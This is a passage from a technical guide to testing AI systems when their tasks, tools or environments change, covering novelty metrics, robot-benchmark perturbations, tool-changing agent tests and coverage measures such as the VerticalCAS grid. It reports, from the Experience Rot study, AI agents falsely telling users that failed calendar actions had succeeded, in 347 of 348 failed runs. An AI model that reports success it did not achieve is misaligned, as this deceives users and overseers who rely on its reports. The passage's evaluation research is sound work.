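The tested system recovered during the trial, rising from 35% to 72%. The 72% affects only the final share, which is hard to interpret without knowing how the baseline system did. Dividing 72 by 80 gives 0.90. This ratio is not a SAIL-ON metric, but it shows more directly how close the system came to ordinary performance.

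None of the reaction metrics uses the tested system's own results before the change. A system that won 60% of its games both before and after the change has the same overall reaction performance, 0.75, as one that fell from 95% to 60%, even though the second lost more than a third of its wins. The share can also make a poor system look good, because a system that wins 2% of its games when the baseline system wins 1% gets the same 0.67 as one that wins 60% when the baseline wins 30%. An evaluation should therefore report both systems' success rates before and after the change alongside the ratios.

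### What SAIL-ON found

Holder and colleagues report that a good reaction did not depend directly on accurate detection. Some systems kept working because the change did not affect anything their method relied on. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the programme, in which independent evaluators tested a Monopoly-playing agent in trials of 100 games against three standard opponents. In each trial, the evaluators introduced one hidden change during one of the games and kept it for the rest of the trial. The agent won 76.5% of games without a change. Each cell in the table gives the share of trials with correct detection, then the share of games won after the change.

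| Kind of change | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes of object or action | 40%, 71.1% | 47%, 64.9% | 48%, 28.9% |
| Changed attributes, such as rents | 90%, 70.5% | 90%, 94.4% | 75%, 61.5% |
| Changed representation, such as the positions of properties | 52%, 75.0% | 32%, 78.1% | 32%, 81.6% |

With hard changes of representation, the agent detected only 32% of the changes but won 81.6% of its games. With hard new classes, it detected 48% and won 28.9%. Across the nine cells, the correlation between detection and winning was only about 0.17.

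The agent's design helps explain this. It chooses each move by estimating the value of the resulting position from current rents, the order of the properties and the odds of the dice, and it reads many of these from the state of the game. A new rent therefore enters the calculation even if the agent doesn't report a change, but a new class of object or action may have no place in it. Similarly, an airline agent that looks up the change fee for every request would handle a new fee correctly, while one that relies on a memorised price list would get it wrong.

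The evaluators' difficulty labels also failed to predict the agent's performance, since it won more games after hard changes of representation than after easy ones. Holder and colleagues say there is no clear way to measure difficulty in advance, partly because difficulty depends on the system. In *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022) tried to predict it by having 50 random agents play a version of Angry Birds and comparing the solutions they found before and after each of 12 changes. Systems designed to handle novelty then passed 39.5% of levels with changes rated easy, 38.7% with medium ones and 22.1% with hard ones. The method identified a hard group but barely separated easy from medium, and it was unreliable for individual changes. One change rated easy and one rated hard each lowered the pass rate by 13 percentage points.

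The designers also built methods for agents to describe a change in terms of the eight types, but these did not significantly improve how well the agents adapted. Whether a system could gather information had more effect on the kind of test. A system that acts can explore, as an airline agent can by querying a tool again or asking the customer, whereas an image classifier needs someone to label the new images.

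The firewall also made it difficult for outside reviewers to check results that depended on hidden changes. The airline's evaluators could publish the changes once they had finished using them, but they would then need new ones for the next version of the agent.

### Robots on altered tasks

Since 2025, several groups have altered LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Many vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, succeed at more than 90% of the original tasks. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that the test tasks differ from the training tasks only by tiny shifts in where the objects start. When they moved the objects further or changed the task, success fell to zero in some settings. Models reached for a bottle of salad dressing that was no longer there, and performed nearly the same movement when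 the instruction was a meaningless string of letters.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied the layout of objects, the camera, the robot's starting pose, the wording of instructions, the lighting, the background and the image noise. The benchmark contains 10,030 altered tasks. When only one factor changed, the score of the model OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.1% to 59.7% with a different camera view and to 37.2% with a different starting pose, but only to 92.4% with a different background. The score of π0 fell from 94.2% to 15.8% with a different camera view and to 6.6% with a different starting pose.

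Rewording the instructions had a fairly small effect on OpenVLA-OFT, which still succeeded 81.5% of the time. Fei and colleagues then removed the instructions altogether, and the model did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they named a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero. The model had seemed robust to rewording largely because it wasn't using the instructions. A set of metamorphic tests therefore needs to include changes that should alter the response.

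*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) matched every altered run with an unaltered run of the same task, with the same goal and success check. It applied 22 alterations, such as blurred images and delayed movements, at three strengths. Seven models succeeded in 79% to 97% of unaltered runs but only 39.7% to 62.7% of altered ones. The models' ranking also changed. AVA-VLA narrowly beat CogACT on unaltered runs (95% to 94%) but lost on altered ones (49.7% to 58.3%).

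Test materials can unintentionally reveal a change to the system. According to *ELMO* (2026), the instruction field in LIBERO-Plus can include text from the name of the altered file, such as a camera identifier. *ELMO* removes this text before testing. Evaluators should check the exact input the system receives, since stray text can reveal the change or confuse the system in a way no real user would.

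Scores on altered tasks have since risen. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs that included altered scenes, which raised its LIBERO-Plus score from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with altered cameras, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with altered starting poses. The model had trained on these kinds of alteration, so the improvement is weak evidence that it would cope with others.

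Later models did better without training on the altered tasks. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports 99.0% on LIBERO and 82.5% on LIBERO-Plus for the same model, and *E0.5* (2026) reports 88.8% on LIBERO-Plus. But the developers of both could study the seven published kinds of alteration, so the test situations were new only to the models. The planning model that Liu and colleagues trained improved from 18.1% to 71.0% on LIBERO-PRO and from 19.2% to 72.2% on LIBERO-Plus. The LIBERO-Plus result is better evidence of handling new situations, because the model had practised the LIBERO-PRO tasks from other starting states.

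A system that copes better with new tasks can still be worse at familiar ones. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a reasoning model trained by trial and error in simulation with π0.5, which learned from demonstrations. On LIBERO-PRO, the reasoning model completed 57.4% of new tasks in familiar scenes, against 0.75% for π0.5, and succeeded 57.5% of the time when objects swapped positions, against 20.8%. On the original LIBERO tasks, however, it succeeded only 74.4% of the time, whereas π0.5 reached 97% in Chen and colleagues' tests. If these rates held in a real workplace, π0.5 would complete more jobs overall unless new tasks made up more than about 29% of the work.

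### Language-model agents whose tools change

Some recent tests of language-model agents change the environment so that the usual way of doing a task stops working. They go further than the paraphrases and temporary faults in the Princeton reliability study because the agent has to find another way to reach the same goal.

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal. Their program, AGNI, starts from successful solutions to a task and lists the assumptions they depend on, for instance that the agent can write files to a certain folder. It then breaks one of these assumptions without changing the instruction or the grader. AGNI keeps the altered task only if the original solution fails, an adapted one succeeds, and GPT-5.5 solves the task at least once. A language model also rates how plausible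 the change would be in real use, and the researchers used these ratings to balance the test sets.

Across seven models, average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on one set of tasks, from 63.6% to 37.6% on another and from 56.2% to 39.8% on a third. Results on the original tasks did not reliably predict which models would adapt. On the first set, GPT-5.4-mini outscored Kimi-2.6 by 94.5% to 92.7% before the changes but trailed it by 61.9% to 74.7% after them. Random changes to a computer would probably reduce success less, because AGNI discards changes that leave the original solution working.

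Singh and colleagues also ran the altered tasks with a description of the exact change in the instruction. They calculated the share of the lost performance that this recovered as

recovery = [P(told) − P(not told)] / [P(original) − P(not told)].

On the first set, recovery averaged 71.7%. The remaining loss came from tasks that agents could not do reliably even when they knew what had changed. Running all three versions would help the airline decide whether to improve how its agent finds out about changes or how it responds to them.

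The high recovery can be reconciled with SAIL-ON's finding that characterizing a change helped little, because SAIL-ON agents had to work out a description themselves, and the type of a change is much less useful than its exact details. The results for individual models agree better with SAIL-ON, since noticing a change did not always lead a model to revise its strategy. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognized that something was different in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its strategy in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%.

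Training helped a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, adapt. After training on ordinary tasks, it solved 56.9% of original tasks and 11.1% of altered ones. Training on pairs of original and altered tasks raised these rates to 59.8% and 29.5%. Having the model also state the purpose of each action during training, such as inspecting or diagnosing, raised them to 64.3% and 37.9%.

An agent's own experience can make a change harder to handle. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, had agents complete a task with a calendar, task list or mail service, changed one detail of the service without notice, and gave them a similar task. In one run, the calendar's field for participants changed from "attendees" to "guests". The agent used the old name even though the tool's current definition listed the new one. The calendar accepted the request but ignored the unknown field, and the agent told the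 user it had scheduled the event.

With incomplete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, compared with 100% for agents with experience of the current version and 23% for those with experience of the old version. With complete documentation, agents without experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on the kind of change, but those with experience of the old version succeeded in 26% to 49%. They reported success in 347 of their 348 failed runs, so an evaluator has to check the stored result instead of trusting the agent's account.

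If the airline's agent keeps notes from earlier conversations, testing it with empty notes could miss this problem. A SAIL-ON trial would be more likely to expose it, because the agent handles ordinary requests before the change occurs. Among the remedies Xu and colleagues tried, announcing that there had been an update barely helped. Checking the result after each change worked, but it more than doubled the number of calls to the model.

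*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on large collections of tools that change over six versions. A program renames, splits or merges tools and checks that every original function remains available. The best system completed 42.3% of the tasks. Methods that let agents build up reusable skills helped at first, but the gains did not carry over consistently to later versions.

The success criterion in *Δτ-Bench* is too lenient for the airline. A run passes if the agent makes all the required database changes, even if it also makes others. An agent that moved the right passenger to a new flight and cancelled somebody else's booking could pass. The airline can reuse the method of altering tools, but it should score the results with its own pass criteria.

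### Deciding whether a change leaves the domain

A developer whose system fails one of these tests can object, sometimes rightly, that the change created a different job. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), which describes a Monopoly simulator, acknowledges that extreme rule changes can amount to a change of domain. In the SAIL-ON example, a chess player wins by capturing one piece of each type. That changes what counts as success, so a developer could reasonably say that the game is no longer chess.

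Limits on the size of a change help, but they do not settle the question. Zhou and colleagues require each altered task to stay within a set distance of the original,

dist(x, x′) ≤ δ,

where x is the original version of the part they alter and x′ the new one. They also require a minimum difference between the two tasks, so that the change is not trivial. These limits are meant to keep a task feasible and worth testing, but whether it belongs to a particular buyer's domain depends on the buyer. LIBERO-Plus moves the camera up to twice as far from the scene. A factory that has bolted its camera in place can leave such changes out of its domain, as long as the written description says how far the camera may move.

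It also helps to know whether people can handle the change. Gamage and colleagues had human players attempt their altered tasks to show that people could adapt. The airline could give experienced staff a changed request, with only the agent's tools and documents. If they cannot handle it either, the test may be impossible or the policy may have a gap. Their success would not prove that the request is inside the domain, because staff may also be able to handle requests outside it, such as a message in Portuguese.

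Somebody should use the written domain to rule on each change before the first run. Developers cannot do this without seeing the hidden changes, so the airline could ask the owner of its booking policy and a second person to do it independently. Their rulings might look like this.

| Change | Ruling | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| The booking tool gives times in UTC and labels them | Inside, because the tool works and the request is ordinary | Books the flight the customer asked for and gives the local time |
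| The booking tool gives times in UTC without a label | Unclear, because the domain does not cover tools that return misleading data | None until the airline amends the domain |
| The destination airport closed an hour ago | Inside, because the domain includes flight changes | A response on the experts' list |
| A third version of the policy comes into force | Outside, because the domain lists two versions | Transfers the customer |
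| A customer's AI assistant writes the messages | Unclear, because the domain does not say who may write | None until the airline amends the domain |

Changes outside the domain are still useful for testing the fallback, but their results should be counted separately. If it is unclear whether a change falls within the domain, the airline should either amend the domain before the test or drop the case, and record how many cases it dropped and why. Developers can read the two people's rulings on old changes that the evaluators no longer use, and object to how they interpret the domain without learning anything about the next test.

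## Measuring how much of the domain the tests cover

Once the airline has collected its test cases, it needs to know which parts of the domain they miss. A coverage figure means little without its denominator, the number of conditions, combinations or scenarios that the tests could have included. The airline's array of 20 tests, for example, has several quite different coverage scores, depending on which of these is counted.

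| Denominator | Size | Included in the 20 tests | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values of the six conditions | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Pairs of values | 164 | 164 | 100% |
| Triples of values | 706 | At most 400 | At most 57% |
| Full combinations | 1,080 | 20 | 1.9% |

De Gelder and colleagues, following earlier work on autonomous robots, say that a coverage measure should give a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. Kilometres driven do not meet this requirement, because a car can always drive further. The number of failures found does not meet it either, because nobody knows how many failures there are. Similarly, "2,000 test conversations" measures the airline's testing effort but not its coverage, because there is no total to compare it with.

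Evaluators also have to decide how high the coverage score should be. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of driving-system testing at several companies, reports that practitioners described ways to keep adding scenarios but no established method for telling when they had enough. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of the same field, also lists choosing coverage targets as an unsolved problem.

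### Single conditions and combinations

The simplest measure takes one condition at a time. If V is the set of allowed values of a condition and T the set of values that appear in the tests, then

coverage of the condition = |T ∩ V| / |V|,

where the bars stand for the number of members. The airline needs only five tests to include every value of every condition, because no condition has more than five values. Each test contains 15 pairs, however, so these five tests include at most 75 of the 164 pairs, or 46%.

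*WM-Cov* (2026), which measures coverage in driving simulations, combines the two kinds of score:

coverage = α · (weighted average over single conditions) + (1 − α) · (coverage of pairs).

The evaluator chooses α between 0 and 1. The airline's five tests miss more than half of the pairs, but they could score 73% with α = 0.5 and 95% with α = 0.9. Reporting the two scores separately is clearer.

For combinations of any size, let Uᵗ be the set of valid t-way combinations and Dᵗ the set of those that appear in a dataset D. The t-way coverage of D is

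CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|.

Lanus and Freeman's *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* gives a small example with an orca, a wolf, an otter and an owl. It describes each animal by whether it has hair, whether it bears live young, and whether it lives in the ocean or the woods. Three features with two values each make 12 pairs of values. The four animals include 10 of them, so the 2-way coverage is 10/12, or 83%. The two missing pairs are having hair without bearing live young, and living in the ocean without bearing live young.

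The score gives these two gaps equal weight, even though the first describes a handful of species, such as the platypus, and the second describes most fish. The airline's pair coverage has the same limitation.

Lanus and Freeman also point out that such measures record only whether a combination appears, while how often it appears affects a system that learns from data. If the airline's development data contain a single German request in which a tool times out, that pair counts as covered. An evaluator can instead require a minimum number of examples, which makes a high score harder to reach but more informative.

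### Comparing two datasets

The airline may also want to know how far real requests differ from those its developers worked with. Set difference coverage compares two datasets directly. For datasets A and B,

SDCCᵗ(A, B) = |Aᵗ \ Bᵗ| / |Aᵗ|,

where Aᵗ \ Bᵗ is the set of t-way combinations that appear in A but not in B. The result is 0 if B contains every combination in A, and 1 if the two have none in common. A high score therefore means a large gap, despite the word "coverage" in the name.

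Suppose 140 of the 164 pairs appear in the airline agent's logs, and 7 of those 140 are absent from the development data. The set difference coverage of the logs relative to the development data is 7/140, or 5%, which is the share of pairs sent by customers that are new to the developers. If the development data contain 152 pairs, 133 of them also appear in the logs and 19 do not. The set difference coverage of the development data relative to the logs is therefore 19/152, or 12.5%, which is the share of pairs the developers prepared for that have not come up.

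It would be useful if the first figure predicted how often the agent will fail. When Cody and colleagues trained a classifier on upright digits and tested it on rotated ones, they found mixed evidence that the figure predicts the failure rate.

| Rotation | Accuracy | Test pairs absent from training | Training pairs absent from test | Test images with an absent pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 1.6% |
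| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% | 3.8% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% | 17% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% | 21% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% | 25% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 32% |

The third column corresponds to the airline's 5%. It stays between 5% and 10% while accuracy falls from 95% to 17%, so it would have been a poor warning of the drop. One reason is that it counts kinds of pair and ignores how many images contain them. At both 15 and 60 degrees, 7% of the test pairs were new, but 1.6% of the images contained a new pair at 15 degrees and 21% did at 60.

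Counting images would still not have been enough. At 90 degrees, the classifier correctly classified only 21% of the images whose pairs had all appeared in training, and these images accounted for nearly two thirds of its errors. The four properties that Cody and colleagues recorded did not capture everything that makes a rotated digit hard to read.

The reverse figure, in the fourth column, rises steadily as accuracy falls. Cody and Freeman (2023) used the reverse figure for a wider study, *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, because it had correlated better with error. They trained three simple classifiers on each of six public datasets, on subjects from wine to breast cancer. For each classifier, they separated the test cases it got right from those it got wrong and calculated the share of training combinations absent from each group. The two shares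 differed in nearly every case, which they took as evidence that the measure can predict errors.

The size of the groups could explain much of this difference. A classifier that is right 90% of the time leaves a small group of errors, and a small group will lack more of the training combinations than a large one, whatever it contains. Cody and Freeman found larger differences for more accurate classifiers. The difference nearly vanished only for a classifier with 48% accuracy, whose two groups were almost equal in size. Group size alone would produce both results. The airline would see the same effect if it compared its development data with logs from one quiet afternoon, because a few dozen requests contain few pairs even if the agent handles them all correctly.

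The results also varied between datasets. Cody and Freeman tried to reduce this variation with metric learning, which transforms the data so that examples of different classes lie further apart. The best of three such methods increased the difference in 10 of 18 comparisons and did not change it significantly in 5. It reduced the difference in the other 3, all of which used a dataset of rice grains.

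Lanus and Freeman describe a case in which the difference in coverage matched the difference in errors. A model trained to classify aircraft in images of Southern California did worse on images of Northern California, but a model trained on the northern images did no worse on the southern ones. The northern images covered 10% more of the southern pairs than the southern images covered of the northern pairs. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single comparison between two regions.

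The choice of conditions probably matters more than the direction. Lanus and Freeman describe checking that choice by leaving one combination out of the training data, retraining the model, and comparing its results on test cases with and without that combination. For satellite images of aircraft, image resolution, landscape type and hour of day affected both the share of detections that were correct and the share of aircraft the model found. The steepest camera angle affected neither, so leaving it out would simplify the coverage calculation without losing much. An airline that buys its model cannot usually retrain it but can check whether failure rates differ between the values of each condition.

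The seven pairs behind the airline's 5% are therefore more useful than the percentage itself, which the airline should not treat as a forecast. Each pair shows where to add a test. The airline can also count how many real requests contain one of these pairs and measure the failure rate on those requests separately.

### A grid for collision avoidance

Conditions such as altitude are continuous, so an evaluator has to divide them into bins before measuring coverage. A cell is a combination of one bin from each condition, and coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one test. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues applied this approach to VerticalCAS in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), partly because European aviation guidance calls for coverage of the whole operating domain.

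VerticalCAS is an open-source research system meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) modelled it on an early version of the ACAS X system for large crewed aircraft. Once a second, VerticalCAS gives the pilot an advisory, such as to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Stefani and colleagues described each moment of an encounter with five variables.

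| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the other aircraft relative to one's own (h) | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach (τ) | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | Nine advisories | 9 | 1 |

The original bins make 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells. Stefani and colleagues then reduced two variables to one bin each. They fixed the other aircraft's vertical rate because that aircraft flew level in all their scenarios. They dropped the previous advisory because it serves to keep the advice consistent from one second to the next and does not describe where the aircraft are. This left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 cells.

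Two rules based on the physics of the encounter reduced the number further. The first limits the altitude difference that can still lead to a conflict. A near mid-air collision requires the aircraft to be within 100 feet vertically at the closest approach. If the other aircraft flies level, only one's own aircraft can close the gap, and it climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. In τ seconds, it can therefore close at most 53.3τ feet. The largest altitude difference from which a conflict is still possible is

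h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet.

Ten seconds before the closest approach, for example, the limit is 633 feet, so an aircraft 1,000 feet above is no threat. The limit reaches the edge of the grid when 100 + 53.3τ = 1,500, about 26 seconds before the closest approach. Earlier than that, every altitude in the grid is relevant.

The second rule removes cells in which one's own aircraft is moving away from the other's altitude, either descending while below it or climbing while above it. On this symmetrical grid, it removes half of the cells. Together, the rules leave 76,416 cells, about 60% fewer than 192,000.

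Stefani and colleagues compared this grid with 1.97 million recorded states from their earlier work. The records covered 6,455 of the 192,000 cells, or 3.36%. After the two rules were applied, 76,416 cells remained, and the records covered 2,001 of them, or 2.62%. Coverage fell even though there were fewer cells to cover, because the rules removed more than two thirds of the covered cells. Nobody had designed the original scenarios for coverage, and the method lists the 74,415 missing cells so that new scenarios can be built from them.

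### Whether the cuts removed anything that matters

Stefani and colleagues say the reduction is conservative, so "no safety-relevant combination is discarded". This is true of the altitude limit as long as the other aircraft flies level and one's own aircraft stays within its maximum rate, because in the discarded combinations it cannot reach the other aircraft in time to collide.

The rule about moving away is harder to defend, because VerticalCAS can change the aircraft's direction. Suppose one's own aircraft is 300 feet below a level aircraft and descending at 100 feet per minute, with 15 seconds to go. The rule removes this cell, but a test there could expose an error in the system's advice. If the system wrongly advises a climb of 1,500 feet per minute, and the pilot responds with the gentlest acceleration in Julian and Kochenderfer's model, the aircraft climbs about 330 feet and passes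 about 30 feet above the other one.

The largest cut came before either rule was applied, when fixing the other aircraft's vertical rate and dropping the previous advisory divided the number of cells by 32 × 9 = 288, a reduction of 99.7%. The physical argument for the altitude limit does not justify this step, because that argument already depends on the other aircraft flying level.

The other aircraft's vertical rate can determine whether the two aircraft collide. Suppose it is 1,000 feet above and descending at 3,200 feet per minute while one's own aircraft climbs at the same rate. They approach each other at about 107 feet per second, so ten seconds later they are 67 feet apart vertically. The grid leaves out a 1,000-foot separation at ten seconds because it exceeds the 633-foot limit. The second rule fails in a similar way. If one's own aircraft is 500 feet below and descending at 1,000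 feet per minute while the other descends at 3,000, they reach the same altitude in 15 seconds.

Stefani and colleagues note that if both aircraft can manoeuvre, the altitude limit should use the sum of their maximum rates. This wider limit would reach 1,500 feet at about 13 seconds, but their case study does not include such encounters. The version of VerticalCAS in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) takes the other aircraft's vertical rate as an input, so its advice can depend on a variable that the reduced grid leaves out.

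Coverage also depends on the previous advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer trained a separate neural network for each of the nine previous advisories, so one recorded state in a cell of the reduced grid may have exercised only one of them. According to *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), the previous advisory also determines which advisories the system may issue next.

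*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) shows how much safety can depend on the previous advisory and the other aircraft's vertical speed. It used mathematical proof to check the VerticalCAS networks over their full range of inputs, with the other aircraft flying level and the "clear of conflict" advisory excluded. The networks were safe when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend", and unsafe after the other six. In one failure, the system told the pilot to climb and then reversed its advice, which led to a near mid-air collision six seconds later. When the other aircraft was climbing or descending, the two safe networks also failed in some encounters.

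These results apply to particular networks. Julian and Kochenderfer proved that a smaller set of VerticalCAS networks was safe under stated limits on aircraft acceleration. But if the previous advisory can make the difference between safe and unsafe behaviour in even one version of the system, an evaluator cannot assume in advance that it is irrelevant to safety.

Restoring the previous advisory as a variable would raise the denominator from 76,416 to 687,744 cells, even with the other aircraft still flying level. The number of covered cells, now 2,001, would be between 2,001 and 18,009, depending on how many previous advisories the records include for each current cell, so coverage would be between 0.29% and 2.62%. The written domain should also specify that it includes only cases where the other aircraft is flying level, since a reader who sees a range of ±3,200 feet per minute in the list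 of variables would expect the tests to cover it.

### What a covered cell shows

Covering a cell means only that at least one test took place there. Stefani and colleagues therefore call coverage an "exercising criterion" and treat it as necessary but not sufficient for safety. The system may have failed in a covered cell, so the airline should list the results for each cell as well as the coverage.

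A single pass is also weak evidence. Stefani and colleagues cite Jeffrey Voas's model of software faults, in which a test exposes a fault only if it runs the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's internal state, and the corrupted state changes the output. Covering a cell is comparable to the first step. For example, an airline agent that misreads German dates as month-first can still pass a German cancellation test if the day and month are the same number.

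The size of the cells affects both the meaning of a pass and the score. In the VerticalCAS grid, each cell spans 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical rate and one second. If an evaluator instead used cells of 300 feet, 800 feet per minute and five seconds, each would contain 10 × 4 × 5 = 200 of the old ones, and the 192,000 cells would become 960. The records that covered 6,455 small cells would fall into at least 33 large ones and possibly all 960, so the score could be anywhere from 3.4% to 100%, depending on how the records were spread. Merging cells into equal groups never lowers the score and often raises it without any new tests.

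Small cells can reveal gaps that large ones hide, but they may need more tests than anyone can run. Stefani and colleagues suggest using smaller bins where a variable has more influence on safety, but used equal-sized bins in their case study. The evaluator should at least fix the bins before seeing the results and explain their size. For altitude, Stefani and colleagues chose bins slightly smaller than the height of an Airbus A320.

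Adding a condition lowers the coverage score, whereas merging cells raises it. If the airline discovered that long conversations cause failures and added conversation length, with three possible values, to its domain, the number of full combinations would rise from 1,080 to 3,240. Its 20 tests would then cover 0.6% of them instead of 1.9%. The score would fall even though the description of the domain had improved, so a team that has to meet a coverage target has a reason to leave such conditions out.

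### Scenarios from driving data

De Gelder and colleagues measure coverage of whole scenarios instead of single moments. They use scenario categories, such as another car cutting in, and tags that add detail, such as a truck being present. They distinguish two kinds of coverage, one comparing the collected scenarios with the operating domain and the other comparing them with the driving data they came from.

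For the first kind, let L be the set of tags, C the set of categories, and N(l, c) the number of scenarios in category c with tag l. If the evaluator wants at least n examples of each, then

tag coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(l, c)) / (n · |L| · |C|),

where the sum runs over every tag in every category. The minimum prevents a thousand examples of one combination from making up for the absence of another.

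The second kind needs no list of tags. If M(t) is the number of scenarios under way at moment t, and the data contain |T| moments, then

time coverage(n) = Σ min(n, M(t)) / (n · |T|).

With n = 1, this is the share of moments that belong to at least one scenario. A similar measure is the share of relevant road users, such as all vehicles within a certain distance, that appear in at least one scenario. A stricter version also requires them to appear in a scenario for the whole time they are nearby.

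De Gelder and colleagues tried the measures on highD, a set of drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They treated each of 109,986 vehicles as the one under test and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories with 18 tags. Tag coverage was 100% with n = 10. The rarest combination, a vehicle changing lane to the right while the vehicle under test changed lane in front of another, occurred 12 times. The tags described vehicle types, positions, speeds and manoeuvres, so the 100% figure does not measure coverage of rain or darkness.

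Time coverage was only about 75%. The rest of the time, either there was no other vehicle or none was doing anything that matched the ten categories. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead raised the score to 100%. This addition may have been sensible, but de Gelder and colleagues warn that broad categories can easily raise the score. Two categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving on another road", would also cover every moment but leave out what the other vehicles do.

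The measure based on road users was harder to satisfy. It reached 100% only for vehicles within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. At 15 metres, it missed some vehicles, mostly in traffic jams, where the car beyond the one in front can be very close. Errors in recognising scenarios also affect the scores. Falsely detecting a cut-in can raise the coverage, and missing real ones can lower it.

Raising one kind of coverage tends to lower the other. With rare categories added, the set of categories covers more of the driving data, but there are also more combinations of tag and category with few or no examples. Some of these combinations may be nearly impossible, such as a cut-in on a one-lane road, so 100% coverage of combinations is not always a sensible target.

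The airline can use the second kind of coverage to check its description of the domain. Suppose 9,400 of 10,000 logged requests fit one of its five request types. Coverage is 94%, and staff should read the other 600 requests to find out what those customers wanted. Adding an "other" type would raise coverage to 100%, but the airline still wouldn't know what those customers wanted.

*What Did I Learn?* (2025) proposes a measure similar to the first kind, which counts how often each type of road context appears in a route planner's training data. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) object that tags rely on expert knowledge and cannot reveal a kind of scenario that no tag describes. Instead, they had a neural network sort three-second scenes from highD into categories by similarity.

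Roßberg and colleagues found that the number of scenarios a dataset needs depends strongly on the number of categories. They calculated how large a dataset must be to give 95% confidence that it includes every known category and any new one that makes up at least one scenario in 1,000. The answer was 3,853 scenarios with 64 categories and 35,773 with 253. Their training data contains 9,841 scenarios, which is more than enough for 64 categories but about a quarter of what 253 categories require. The calculated sizes are approximate because the researchers ran far fewer simulations than their own formula called for.

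Scenes within the finer categories were more alike, but this finer grouping did not help the network predict whether a vehicle would change lane. Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable way to choose the best number of categories. Letting software form the categories reduces the dependence on experts, but someone still has to choose how many to use as the denominator when calculating coverage.

### Activity inside the network

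All the measures so far describe the inputs. A neural network's internal activity may differ greatly between two situations that look alike to a person, or be almost the same for two that look different. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure coverage inside the network, much as software engineers measure which lines of a program their tests have run.

The original measure, neuron coverage, dates from 2017. It counts a neuron as covered if at least one test pushes its output above a threshold:

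neuron coverage = (neurons that exceed the threshold in at least one test) / (all neurons).

Later versions of neuron coverage divide each neuron's output range into intervals, look for outputs outside the range seen in the training data, or examine groups of neurons together. Surprise adequacy, a related idea, measures how much the network's behaviour on a test input differs from its behaviour on the training data. A large difference may mean that training did not prepare the network for that input.

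These measures are useful only if higher coverage helps to find faults, and several studies have questioned whether it does. In 2019, Li and colleagues reported that, in initial experiments, the neuron coverage of ordinary test inputs did not correlate with the number of errors. They also argued that most of the patterns such measures count can arise only from adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to mislead the network. Cody and colleagues present their digit experiment as a rebuttal, but they measured combinations of image properties, not neuron activity, and found a correlation in only one of the two directions. Their experiment therefore supports input coverage more than neuron coverage.

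In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested seven coverage measures on several open language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They began with 5,000 inputs that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 altered versions that caused errors or 5,000 that did not. Without the second group for comparison, an increase in coverage might only reflect the larger number of inputs.

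On average, inputs that caused errors increased coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than harmless inputs did. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so coverage is related to errors, but far too weakly for a tester to rely on it. Using coverage to guide test generation produced only slightly more inputs that caused errors.

The choice of threshold had a much larger effect. With the same 5,000 inputs, the neuron coverage of Llama 2 was 97% at a threshold of 0.25, 60% at 0.5 and 37% at 0.75. BERT reached 100% at the lowest threshold, so further tests could not raise its score. One of the newer measures is based on how much the neurons' outputs vary together. Its score fell when Ren and colleagues added inputs, because the new inputs resembled the old ones. A revised version avoids this by ignoring inputs that would lower the score, but its result then depends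 on the order of the tests.

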